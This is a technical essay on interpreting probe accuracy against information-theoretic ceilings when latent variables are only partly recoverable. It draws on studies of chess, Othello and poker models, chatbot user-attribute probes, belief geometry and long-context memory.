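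A false gain can also persist with unlimited data and perfect training. In another example from the same paper, a number takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and an event is more likely when the number isn't zero. A logistic probe given the number can't use it to predict the event, because −1 and 1 have the same effect. Adding the number's square as an input improves the log loss by 0.026 nats. The square contains no new information, since it is a function of the number, but it lets the probe use information that the number already contained.

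### Estimating a ceiling for natural text

Nobody knows the exact posterior for natural text, but we can estimate the accuracy ceiling by training a strong classifier on the raw context. The classifier's accuracy on fresh texts can't exceed the ceiling except by chance, so it gives an approximate lower bound. A probe on the activations gives another, because the activations are computed from the same context.

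A probe on a model's hidden states sometimes beats a classifier that uses features of the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final answer to a hard mathematics problem was wrong. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks, reached 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B. A probe reached 0.81 for both. Since the hidden states hold no evidence that the text lacks, the eleven features must miss some of the evidence in the text, and the highest AUROC achievable from the text is at least 0.81.

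Underestimating the ceiling makes the network look better than it is. If the ceiling in Garg's example had come out as 0.70 instead of 0.76, the probe would seem to recover 91% of the available information instead of 84%. Garg estimated ceilings with several kinds of regression, and the estimates were close to the exact values where those were known, but both test problems were simple.

Another approach uses soft labels, which estimate the posterior for each text. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proves that when there are two classes and the posteriors are exact, averaging the smaller of the two probabilities across examples gives an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable error. One could approximate the posteriors by having many annotators read only the window and name the latent, provided that their answers are like independent draws from the posterior.

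Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, show that estimating soft labels from a limited number of annotators makes the lowest error look too small on average, so the accuracy ceiling looks too high. With a single annotator per text, every soft label is 0 or 1 and the ceiling appears to be 100%. As annotators are added, the bias shrinks faster for clear texts than for doubtful ones. With 50 annotators, they bound the bias at 2.4 percentage points for a text whose posterior is 0.6 and at 0.3 points for one whose posterior is 0.884.

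Ushio and colleagues warn that a model's own confidence isn't enough to estimate the ceiling, even if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The average confidence of a calibrated model equals its own accuracy, so it gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. In the two-topic source, for example, a model that always gives both topics a probability of one half is perfectly calibrated, and the estimate from its confidence would be 50%. Ushio and colleagues prove that isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, gives the correct ceiling in the limit if the soft labels at least rank the cases correctly.

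| Method | Resulting ceiling |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior from a known source | true ceiling |
| Strong classifier on the raw context | estimate from below |
| Any probe on the activations | estimate from below |
| Confidence of a calibrated model | estimate from below |
| Repeated labels drawn from the posterior | too high on average, less so with more labels |

Superficial features of the input may be enough to reach a probe's score, so even an exact ceiling can't establish that the network has inferred anything. Garg therefore also computes a floor, the best score from a limited set of simple inputs. For probes that read the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2's activations, the floor was an R-squared of 0.61, using short letter sequences in the places' names. The published probes' scores were 63% to 77% of the way from this floor to a perfect score. For places within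 New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, so these probes show little beyond what the names alone provide.

### Scores above the ceiling

A probe can score slightly above the true ceiling by chance. With 1,000 test texts and a ceiling of 68.3%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. An excess too large to be chance means that the probe had access to information the calculation left out, or that the calculation was for a different problem.

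Li (2026), in *THEIA*, worked out exact ceilings for a network that reasons with three truth values: true, false and unknown. THEIA consists of modules for arithmetic, order, sets and logic. Four of its inputs are each unknown with probability 0.15, independently of one another, and a probe on each module's output had to say whether any of the four was unknown. The arithmetic module receives only two of them. If either is unknown, the answer is certain. Otherwise the best guess is "none", which is right if the other two are known as well. The ceiling is therefore

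(1 − 0.85²) + 0.85² × 0.85² = 0.7995

The same reasoning gives the ceilings for the other modules:

| Module | Relevant inputs received | Ceiling | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 of 4 | 79.95% | 80.03% |
| Order | 3 of 4 | 90.79% | 91.09% |
| Set | 3 of 4 | 90.79% | 90.77% |
| Logic | 4 of 4 | 100% | 99.76% |

The probe's 80% accuracy equals the ceiling, so the arithmetic module passes on all the relevant information it has. Without the ceiling for comparison, 80% would suggest that the module loses a fifth of the answers.

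The probe on the order module scored 0.3 points above its ceiling. Li offers three possible explanations: the choice of the best training epoch, leakage of information about the missing input during training, and hidden structure in the arithmetic values. The last two are hard to reconcile with the set-up. The order module never receives the fourth input, and if that input is independent of everything the module does receive, no training can put information about it into the output. Chance is enough to explain the excess, since the test set had about 10,000 examples, which gives a standard error of 0.3 points. The excess was similar across the five trained networks, but they were all tested on the same examples, so the same sampling error affected them all.

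A common source of real excess is leakage from later tokens. If a researcher means to read the activation after five words of the two-topic source but reads it after seven, the ceiling rises from 68.3% to 71.0%. Averaging activations over a whole document raises it more. Reading the wrong position can also give the probe less evidence than intended. In the study by Subhnil and colleagues, the position they read for the final step of a solution belonged to an earlier step in about half of the cases.

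Information can also leak if passages from one document appear in both the training and the test set, because the probe can learn to identify the document and output its label. When Subhnil and colleagues assigned solutions to the two sets at random, 97.6% of the validation solutions shared a problem with a training solution. This overlap hardly changed the probe's AUROC, but for the smaller model it more than doubled one difference between types of failure, from 0.037 to 0.085. A test document may also have been in the network's pretraining data, in which case a few words could be enough for the network to identify the author.

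Finally, the estimated ceiling may apply to different labels from the ones the probe is tested on. Ushio and colleagues describe a well-known case with a dataset of small images. The original labels came from the full-size pictures, but the annotators who supplied soft labels saw only the shrunken ones and were often unsure. The lowest achievable error estimated from their answers was higher than the error a good classifier made. A similar mismatch would arise for text if annotators judged a short excerpt but the probe's labels and activations came from a longer one.

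### Locating a failure in a chain of reasoning

Subhnil and colleagues also looked for the step at which a solution becomes hopeless. From many points in each solution, they let the model continue several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first step from which this success rate stays at or below 0.1 for the rest of the solution.

The definition refers to later steps, which a probe reading an unfinished solution can't see. They prove that a function of the text so far can return the best reachable value exactly only if that value has zero variance given the text. The same limit applies to any other latent that the context leaves uncertain, but a probe can still estimate the value's average given the text. They did not measure the variance, so they don't use the proposition to explain their results.

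It also can't explain their main result, because that probe read the completed solution. When the probe was trained directly on the failing steps of Qwen3-4B, its prediction was within two steps of the right one in 46.3% of cases. A rule that used only the solution's length, and always picked a step at the same fairly late relative position, was that close in 46.9% of cases. The probe didn't beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat it by 2.6 points under one of two training schemes. This suggests that the hidden states hold some further information and that each single probe fell short partly because of training error.

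The labels are noisy, so it is unknown how much better a perfect probe could do. Each success rate came from only 4 to 16 continuations. Of the 815 failed solutions that were labelled twice, 84 received a different failure type the second time.

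## What probes find in trained models when the state is partly hidden

The full list of moves in a chess or Othello game determines the contents of every square, so the ceiling on probe accuracy is 100%. The text doesn't fully determine an opponent's cards in poker, a chess player's skill or a chatbot user's age, and researchers have rarely calculated how much uncertainty remains. The same probe score can therefore mean different things in the two kinds of experiment.

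### Games whose moves determine the position

Garg probed Othello-GPT, a transformer that other researchers had trained on lists of Othello moves, using 1,000 games of random legal play. The probes had to classify each square in one of two ways, by the colour of its disc or by whether the disc belongs to the player about to move:

| Labels | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
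| Black, white, empty | 74% | 89% | 80% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 99% | 98% | 81% |

The floor comes from a classifier that is given who placed each disc but not which discs have since been flipped. Since the ceiling is 100%, missing evidence can't explain the linear probe's poor accuracy on colours. The activations show which discs belong to the player about to move, and the network must also track whose turn it is in order to predict legal moves. But a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "theirs" and White is to move, and no weighted sum can combine two facts in this way. Most of the shortfall is therefore information that the activations contain but a linear probe can't read.

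Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 25 and 50 million parameters to predict the next character in 16 million human chess games. A linear probe on the larger model identified the contents of a square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on the same network with random weights. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that easy squares inflated a chess probe's score only slightly. Leaving out blank squares and the initial position lowered the probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed pieces and false alarms, from 0.99 to 0.98.

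The 100% ceiling holds only while the whole game fits in the window. Karvonen's models read at most 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns. In a longer game, the opening moves drop out of the window, and the remaining moves don't fully determine what is on every square. Karvonen found that the models could still make legal moves from a cropped record.

### Hands of poker

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, studied six-player Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. They trained an 87-million-parameter model based on GPT-2 on written records of more than two million simulated hands. They replaced some tokens with a gap marker, moved the missing tokens later in the sequence, and computed the loss only on those. Unlike in ordinary next-token prediction, the model could therefore also use events that came after a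 gap.

A linear probe correctly identified a player's hand rank, such as a pair or two pairs, about 80% of the time, while a non-linear probe, a small neural network, did so about 98% of the time. Hand rank depends only on the player's own cards and the shared ones, so the opponents' hidden cards do not explain any of the linear probe's errors.

That doesn't show that the model had computed the hand rank. A pair is a match between two cards, so if the activation encodes only the individual cards, a non-linear probe can compute the match itself, but a linear probe can't. The scores were highest in the earliest layers, which fits this explanation. A probe on an untrained network would have helped test it, but Kamel and colleagues don't report one.

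The second target was equity, a hand's chance of winning. Kamel and colleagues hid all private cards except the first player's and trained a non-linear probe on equity estimates from simulations. Its output correlated with these estimates at 0.59, an R-squared of about 0.35.

A simpler game shows why this number is hard to interpret. Two players each draw a card from a deck numbered 1 to 52, and the higher card wins. If a probe predicts the actual result from one player's card, the highest possible correlation is 0.59, which matches the poker result only by coincidence. If it predicts the player's chance of winning, averaged over the opponent's possible cards, the highest possible correlation is 1, because the player's own card determines that chance. A score of 0.59 would therefore be the best possible for the first target but poor for the second.

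An equity simulation usually deals the unseen cards at random many times and counts the wins, so its result depends only on the visible cards, apart from sampling noise. If Kamel and colleagues made their labels this way, hidden cards explain little of the shortfall, and because the probe was already non-linear, the likelier causes are the model, the probe's training and noise in the labels. If the labels used the opponents' actual cards, the ceiling could be far below 1. Kamel and colleagues don't specify which method they used or calculate a ceiling.

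### Does the predictor need the whole posterior?

Kamel and colleagues argue that a next-token predictor "must carry information at least as strong as" the posterior over the hidden state. They start from the formula that averages predictions over the posterior. This formula shows that the posterior is enough for prediction, but not that it is necessary. In the earlier three-topic example, two different posteriors gave the same next-token probabilities.

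In poker, predicting the next bet requires much less information than tracking the probability of every combination of opponents' cards. Before any shared cards appear, the five opponents can hold about 10^15 combinations, while the model's activation vector has 768 coordinates. The simulated players bet according to their estimated equity and a randomly chosen playing style. To predict an opponent's next bet, the model therefore needs probabilities for that opponent's equity and style, and it can ignore differences between hands that lead to the same bets.

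Predicting the cards that players show at the end of a hand requires the posterior over those hidden cards. However, it is unclear how often the model had to infer them. The notation has an entry for each player's private cards, and Kamel and colleagues mention hiding the other players' cards only for the equity probe. If the training records listed everyone's cards, predicting the next token would have required little inference about them.

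Kamel and colleagues also prove that the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities, and therefore expect linear probes to work. But a probe reads activations, so this follows only if the activations are linear in the posterior. In their two-coin example, they assume instead that the activation stores the log-odds and that the logits are linear in them, although the two-topic source showed that the true logits flatten out as the log-odds grow. The equity experiment can't show whether a linear probe would work, because its probe was non-linear.

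### Opponents of pretrained models

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on games with hidden information in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026). One was a simplified poker game with three players and 20 cards. In another, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. In four of five inference tasks, linear probes on the middle layers were more accurate than the models' stated answers.

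As a control, Sobotka and colleagues trained linear predictors on the information in the prompt. These performed nearly as well as the probes only at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is nearly the same as the frequency of past actions. They were near chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent was. The models had therefore computed something about the type that a linear probe couldn't have computed from the prompt.

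The probes on the larger models identified the type with more than 75% accuracy when the two types simply had different strategies. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" ones. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty combining several steps of inference, but they caution that the tasks also differ in other ways. The scores would be easier to interpret if we knew the best possible accuracy on each task. If the two types differed only as much as the topics in the two-topic source, a perfect reasoner would identify the type only 79% of the time after 15 rounds, so a score of 75% would be close to the best possible.

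They also compared each round's change in the probes' log-odds with the correct change, which is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest action. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the probes' changes had become too small. Random noise in the probes' output could lower the correlation but wouldn't shrink the average change, so the models probably did give too little weight to later evidence.

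In one comparison, the upper limit was the payoff from the best response to the opponent's true strategy. For Llama 3.1 70B, acting on the probe's estimate would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play. The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate for this, because with two actions it only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

### A chess player's skill

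A chess player's skill is fixed during a game, like the topic of a document, and each move adds some evidence about it. Karvonen used linear probes to predict White's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from activations between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a network with random weights. Most ratings in the data were between 1550 and 1900, so an error of 150 points is still large relative to the usual range.

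An easier task was to separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 88.6% for the smaller one, compared with about 70% for random networks. Leaving out the players in between makes a higher accuracy possible, because players at least 500 points apart differ more in their moves.

The highest achievable accuracy isn't known for either task. Some of the remaining errors may come from games in which a strong player made unusual mistakes or a weak one played well. Karvonen chose the later turns because skill would be hard to judge early in a game, but doesn't report accuracy by move number. If accuracy were still rising at turn 35, that would suggest that some of the errors came from a lack of evidence.

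*Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) reports a large error in estimating ratings from a single game. The players were rated 2922 and 3163, but the trained network estimated 1459 and 1460, close to the average of about 1500. A posterior mean would also stay near the average if the moves carried little evidence of skill, but the paper attributes the error to having few players this strong in the training data. It also notes that players have off days, so a rating is an imperfect label for the skill shown in one game.

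Karvonen found evidence that the model uses its skill estimate. Of 4,000 games that began with random moves, the probe classified 99.4% as low-skill. After 20 random moves, the larger model scored 16.7% against the weakest level of the Stockfish chess engine, compared with 69.6% from the normal starting position. Karvonen then added a "skill vector", the average activation in high-skill games minus the average in low-skill games, and the score rose to 43.2%. The model could evidently play better than it had, and it probably predicted weak moves because strange positions in its training data usually came from weak players.

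Some chess models don't have to infer skill because they receive the skill level as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies one such model, Maia-2, by changing this input while keeping the positions fixed. Comparing otherwise similar models with and without the input would show how much uncertainty about skill worsens prediction at each move.

### Attributes of chatbot users

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display that shows users what probes infer about them from a chatbot's activations. The chatbot was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat. It and GPT-3.5 wrote the training conversations by playing users with given attributes. "Reading" probes used the activation after an added phrase such as "I think the age of this user is", and "control" probes used the end of the user's last message. Garg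 later trained a classifier on the words and letter sequences alone:

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The conversations were generated under instructions to reflect the attribute, so the highest possible accuracy must be close to 100%, and the scores don't show how well the chatbot infers attributes from weaker evidence. Some of the classifier's cues may also be unrelated to the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% for the three attributes tested.

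Chen and colleagues also tested the gender probes on five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users. Averaged over the two genders, the reading probe was 85% accurate and the control probe 70%. Both probes used activations that the chatbot computed from the same comments, and the reading probe's result shows that those comments allow an accuracy of at least about 85%. Missing evidence therefore can't explain the 15-point gap.

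Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. Accuracy for age, gender and education rose during the conversation and averaged 78% after six turns, as one would expect from accumulating evidence. But all the participants had college degrees, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women, so always answering "adult, college, female" would have averaged at least 82%. The probes had no information about the group's makeup, but we can conclude little from 78% accuracy in such a uniform group.

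Accuracy averaged over all turns was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The women's messages may have contained less evidence about the attributes, or the probes may have used it less well. A separate ceiling for each group would help distinguish these explanations.

Three participants noticed that the displayed attributes changed often and no longer reflected what they had said at the start. The early messages may have dropped out of the 4,096-token window, or the chatbot may have used them less. The encoding may also shift, as the title of *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests. A probe trained on short conversations could then fail later in a long one, even if the activation still contained the information. Training a new probe for each turn would show whether this had happened.

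### What a ceiling means for a monitor

Suppose a company wants to detect the 5% of its chatbot's users who are children. The only evidence in a first message is a certain phrase, which 60% of children and 10% of adults use. By Bayes' rule, a user who writes the phrase has a 24% chance of being a child. A monitor that flags these users catches 60% of the children, but 76% of the users it flags are adults. No probe on the model's activations from the first message can catch as many children with fewer false alarms.

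If the user writes the phrase again in a second message, and the two uses are independent given the user's age, the probability rises to 65%. A larger model or a better probe can't provide that second piece of evidence. Until it arrives, the company has to decide how to treat a user who is probably an adult but may be a child.

A monitor should therefore report probabilities that are correct for the chatbot's users. Chen and colleagues' dashboard shows a percentage for each attribute, but its probes learned from conversations split equally among four age groups. If children made up 25% of users instead of 5%, the same phrase would give a 67% probability that the user is a child, instead of 24%. Training on conversations that deliberately display the attribute may also make a probe overconfident when ordinary users give weaker cues.

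### Searching for beliefs without known latents

Because the exact posterior for ordinary text is unknown, researchers can instead give a pretrained model an artificial prompt. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses numbers drawn from a distribution with a known mean and spread. The model's next-token probabilities closely followed the distribution, but its activations for different beliefs lay on smooth, curved surfaces, so a single linear probe may work well over only part of the range.

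Another approach is to search the activations for shapes that beliefs would produce. In small transformers, Shai and colleagues found a triangle of beliefs about three states, with certainty at the corners and doubt in the interior. But similar shapes can arise for other reasons. Jerpelea planted a hidden state that moved between neighbours on a ring of eight states, and found that the average activations for those states also formed a ring. Part of this ring was an artefact, because just after a change the activation still reflected the previous state, which was always a neighbour, and this moved the averages of neighbouring states closer together. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A weaker ring remained in another plane, and the true order of the states fitted it better than any of the other 2,519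 possible orders.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder that had already split the layer's activations into 16,384 features. Levinson grouped features with related directions and fitted triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents to the features' combined activity, which produced 13 candidates. Three candidates from random groups of the same sizes passed the same screening and served as controls. On a small transformer trained on five known hidden processes, the method recovered the beliefs with an average R-squared of 0.61.

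Three unrelated features that respond to different contexts can also fill a triangle. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's coordinates in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed this test, either for points near the corners or for points in the interior, and none of the controls did.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Assigning the five passes at random among the 16 groups would give all five to real candidates 29% of the time. The test also compares at least two independent coordinates with one feature, so two useful features could pass together without representing probabilities.

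In a second test, Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Only groups with recognisable corners qualified, which excluded four of the five that had passed the first test, leaving cluster 768_596 as the only candidate that could pass both. It had the highest score, 0.419, while the controls scored between 0.150 and 0.358.

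The corners of this cluster seem to correspond to text in the third, first and second person. The second-person corner is doubtful because the judge could hardly recognise its text even without any intervention, although most of the samples near a corner were near that one. Near the corners, the coordinates predicted token probabilities slightly better than the best feature did, with an average R-squared of 0.27 against 0.22. In the interior, where a spread-out posterior would lie, the coordinates predicted nothing, while the best feature still reached 0.09. Grammatical person is also a poor test of how a model encodes uncertainty, because pronouns usually make the person obvious.

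Cluster 512_181 did better on prediction, beating its best feature both near the corners and in the interior. But its corners have no consistent meaning, and Levinson suggests that its 26 features may combine several distinctions instead of encoding one belief. Testing these explanations would require texts reliably labeled for the latent variable, which don't yet exist for such features of ordinary language.

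## When more context, memory or training recovers the latent, and when nothing does

If a probe can't recover a latent variable, the remedy depends on where the evidence is. The evidence may have dropped out of the context window, be spread over thousands of other documents, or be in the window but missing from the activation. If the text holds no usable evidence, more context, memory or training won't help.

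### Carrying evidence past the edge of the window

In the earlier story about a left-handed or right-handed narrator, the evidence was a single word that had left the window. A longer window recovers that evidence, and so does a summary that mentions the narrator's handedness. For some latents the summary can be tiny, as in the two-topic source, where the number of a's minus the number of b's replaces a history of any length.

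A transformer can also carry information forward without writing a summary. In a sliding-window layer with a window of W, each position attends only to itself and the W − 1 positions before it, so one layer moves information at most W − 1 positions. The next layer attends to vectors that may already contain information from further back. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) shows that L such layers can reach back L × (W − 1) positions. With 32 layers and a window of 512, the reach is 16,352 tokens.

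This is the longest possible path, and most information may travel a much shorter distance. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the effective reach at a multiple of W that doesn't depend on the number of layers. It attributes this limit to averaging, which dilutes the information, and to residual connections, which copy each position's own vector to the next layer and leave little weight for the other positions.

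Suppose, as a simple model, that each layer keeps 95% of a position's own vector and takes 5% from the average over its window. Over 32 layers, information makes an average of 1.6 moves through attention, averaging about 256 tokens each. The average total distance is about 409 tokens, which is less than one window. This distance grows with the number of layers in this model, so the claim about any depth seems too strong, but for ordinary depths the reach is close to W. Real attention can also put nearly all its weight on one distant token, so only measurements can show how far information travels.

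DeLise and Cromelin measured this with a cache that held the keys and values of the latest 512 tokens. When a new token arrived, they dropped the oldest entry but didn't recompute the others, so those could still contain information about dropped tokens. Each prompt contained a secret code, then filler, then a question about the code. The model chose among four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

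| Model | Code has just left the cache | Eight tokens later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

In a harder test, an early instruction specified which marker would precede the code, and at least 512 tokens of filler came between the instruction and the code. When tested 32 to 256 tokens after the code was dropped, Muse Glimmer chose correctly 62.9% of the time and Mistral 39.9%, while the others were close to chance. These two models have sliding-window layers in their published designs, which may explain their advantage, but the five models differ in many other ways. Choosing among four codes requires only two bits of information, so the results don't show that much of the dropped text survives.

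If a model keeps old cache entries, its activations can depend on tokens that have been dropped from the window. A ceiling on probe performance based only on the latest W tokens can then be too low, so it has to include the evidence from the dropped tokens as well.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size. Each token adds a term to it, computed from the token's key and value. No term is removed, but the terms share one matrix and can obscure one another. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B on finding one fact in a long text. All had a window of 128 tokens, and two also had linear attention. On one task with texts of about 1,000 tokens, the version without linear attention, which kept the first four tokens as well as the window, scored 33.0%, against 17.4% and 1.6%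 for the others. At 4,000 tokens the scores were 9.2%, 4.2% and 1.0%. The linear-attention versions were converted from a finished model with at most 40 million tokens of extra training, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that have a fixed-size memory from the start.

The length of the attention window can affect how well a model learns to use recurrent memory. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* reports that larger windows didn't improve long-context performance in a model that combines sliding-window and recurrent layers. With a short window, the model relied less on attention for distant text, and training improved its recurrent memory.

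Other designs keep full attention in some layers. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model with one such layer for every three sliding-window layers, so the model can still access information from the entire preceding text. Replacing full attention with sliding windows at this ratio, with no other changes, still made the model worse. Giving the sliding-window layers more key and value heads, which let them store more per token, brought a test model close to the performance of full attention. The model evidently needed both access to the old tokens and enough capacity to pass their information on.

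Benchmarks differ greatly in how much context they require. In tests by Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, models with a 64-token window kept 99% of their average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On written mathematics problems, the same window cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.8% to 2.7%, and a 512-token window restored it to 49.2%. One likely reason is that many knowledge questions need only a few words of context, because the model learned the answer in training.

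### Latents that the whole corpus shares

A passage that mentions Lyon rarely gives the city's latitude. But the latitude is the same in every document, so a model can learn it from the whole corpus and store it in its weights. The model can then recover the latitude from a short window that names the city. Such a latent behaves like a parameter of the statistical model, as described in the first section, which a large corpus can determine even if no single document does.

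Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how word counts alone can hold this kind of information. Their example is the time of year. Each passage has a hidden time t, and each word i has a season t_i in which it is most common, such as winter for "ski". The probability of the word is

p(i | t) = p(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

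where g peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words are independent given t, averaging over all times gives the probability that two words occur together:

p(i, j) = p(i) × p(j) × (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

K depends only on how far apart the two words' seasons are. For example, if g is a cosine wave of height 0.5, K is a cosine wave of height 0.125. Two words with the same season then occur together 12.5% more often than chance, and two words half a year apart 12.5% less often. The co-occurrence counts therefore show how far apart the words' seasons are, even if no passage states its date.

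Word-embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word from counts of how often words occur together. Karkada and colleagues prove that if these counts depend only on the distance in time or space between the things the words name, the vectors' main components are sine and cosine waves, with the slowest waves largest. The two largest components place the months on a circle, and the activations of large language models show the same shape. For historical years or places on a map, a linear probe can add up several waves to approximate the coordinate. Its squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r for years and 1/√r for maps, where r is the number of components.

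The pattern remains even without sentences that mention two months. From a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia, the researchers removed every entry for a pair of months. Vectors with 1,000 coordinates still placed the months on a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). The removed entries were at most 144 of 625 million, and many other words also depend on the season. As the number of seasonal words grows, the seasonal pattern gets stronger, but removing a fixed number of entries does no more damage. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

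Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can infer a new latent from scattered documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each of five cities, identified only by code names such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards, without any of these statements in its context, the model gave the city's real name 56% of the time.

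In another task, each training document showed flips of a coin with a hidden bias. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence. The fine-tuned models were often wrong about the bias in absolute terms, but for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5, the probabilities the model gave to the two values were enough to tell which coin it had been trained on.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents into the context of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, without letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed on the cities and the coins. For the cities, the context contained enough evidence to identify the latent, but the model couldn't work it out in time to answer. Three exact distances generally fix a point on the globe, so many noisy ones leave little doubt about which major city is meant.

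Later work suggests that fine-tuning sometimes only has to connect a new name to a concept the model already represents. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city task and a similar one with hidden functions on Gemma 3 12B. Adding one learned vector to the activations at the code name worked at least as well as fine-tuning. This vector had little in common with the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real concept minus that for the code name, and repeated training runs gave different vectors. A researcher who looks for the stored latent only along the obvious direction may therefore miss it.

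Training can also build a structure that wasn't there before. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had transformers memorise graphs in which many separate paths lead out from one centre. The training data contained only pairs of neighbouring points, yet the vectors for the two ends of a path ended up closer together than those for ends of different paths. After additional training on three quarters of the paths, models named the first step towards an unseen endpoint with up to 100% accuracy. When each problem instead lists a new graph in the context, models trained on next-token prediction fail even on tiny graphs, although the window contains the complete answer.

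### Making the activation keep what the window reveals

In the earlier three-topic example, a perfect next-token predictor may give the contexts "c c" and "a b" the same final activation although their posteriors differ. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training task that penalises this. A second, smaller network predicts the next final activation from the current one and the next token.

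Write h_t for the final activation after t tokens, and T for the length of the text. The theorem behind the method has two conditions:

1. Next-token consistency: h_t gives the true probabilities of token t + 1.
2. Transition consistency: h_t and token t + 1 together determine h_{t+1}.

If both hold exactly, h_t is a belief state in a broad sense: it gives the same probabilities for the entire rest of the text as the full context does. The proof works backwards from the end. At position T − 1 only one token remains, and the first condition covers it. Now suppose that h_{k+1} gives the right probabilities for everything after token k + 1. The first condition says that h_k gives the right probabilities for token k + 1. For each value of that token, the second condition supplies h_{k+1}, which takes care of the rest:

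p(tokens k + 1 to T | h_k) = p(token k + 1 | h_k) × p(tokens k + 2 to T | h_{k+1})

So h_k is a belief state too, and the argument repeats back to the first token.

In the three-topic example, adding the word a to "c c" and to "a b" leads to different correct predictions, so the two new activations must differ. The second network can't produce two results from the same inputs, so the activations after "c c" and "a b" must already have been different. Their logits are equal, so the activations must differ in directions that don't affect the logits. The diversity condition of Liu, Gong and colleagues rules out such directions. For a source like this one, the final activation therefore can't contain an exact belief state if their condition holds.

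The theorem doesn't imply that the activation is compact or that the posterior is linear in it, since an activation that stored the whole context would meet both of the theorem's conditions. The extra task also doesn't add evidence about the latent.

Teoh and colleagues compared the method with ordinary next-token training:

| Test | Next-token training | With next-latent prediction |
|---|---|---|
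| Legal next turns on taxi routes | 100% | 100% |
| Valid taxi routes despite forced detours | 85% | 95% |
| Effective dimension of the taxi model's activations | 160 | 53 |
| Arithmetic puzzles solved | 33.1% | 54.8% to 58.7% |
| Average on language benchmarks | 58.8% | 58.8% to 59.2% |

The taxi data consisted of 91 million random routes through Manhattan. Both models always predicted a legal next turn on familiar kinds of routes, so this test couldn't detect that one model's map was less reliable. Training a model to predict several future tokens directly also helped. With eight additional tokens, this method matched next-latent prediction on the detours and solved 57.3% of the puzzles, so part of the gain comes from any training to predict further ahead.

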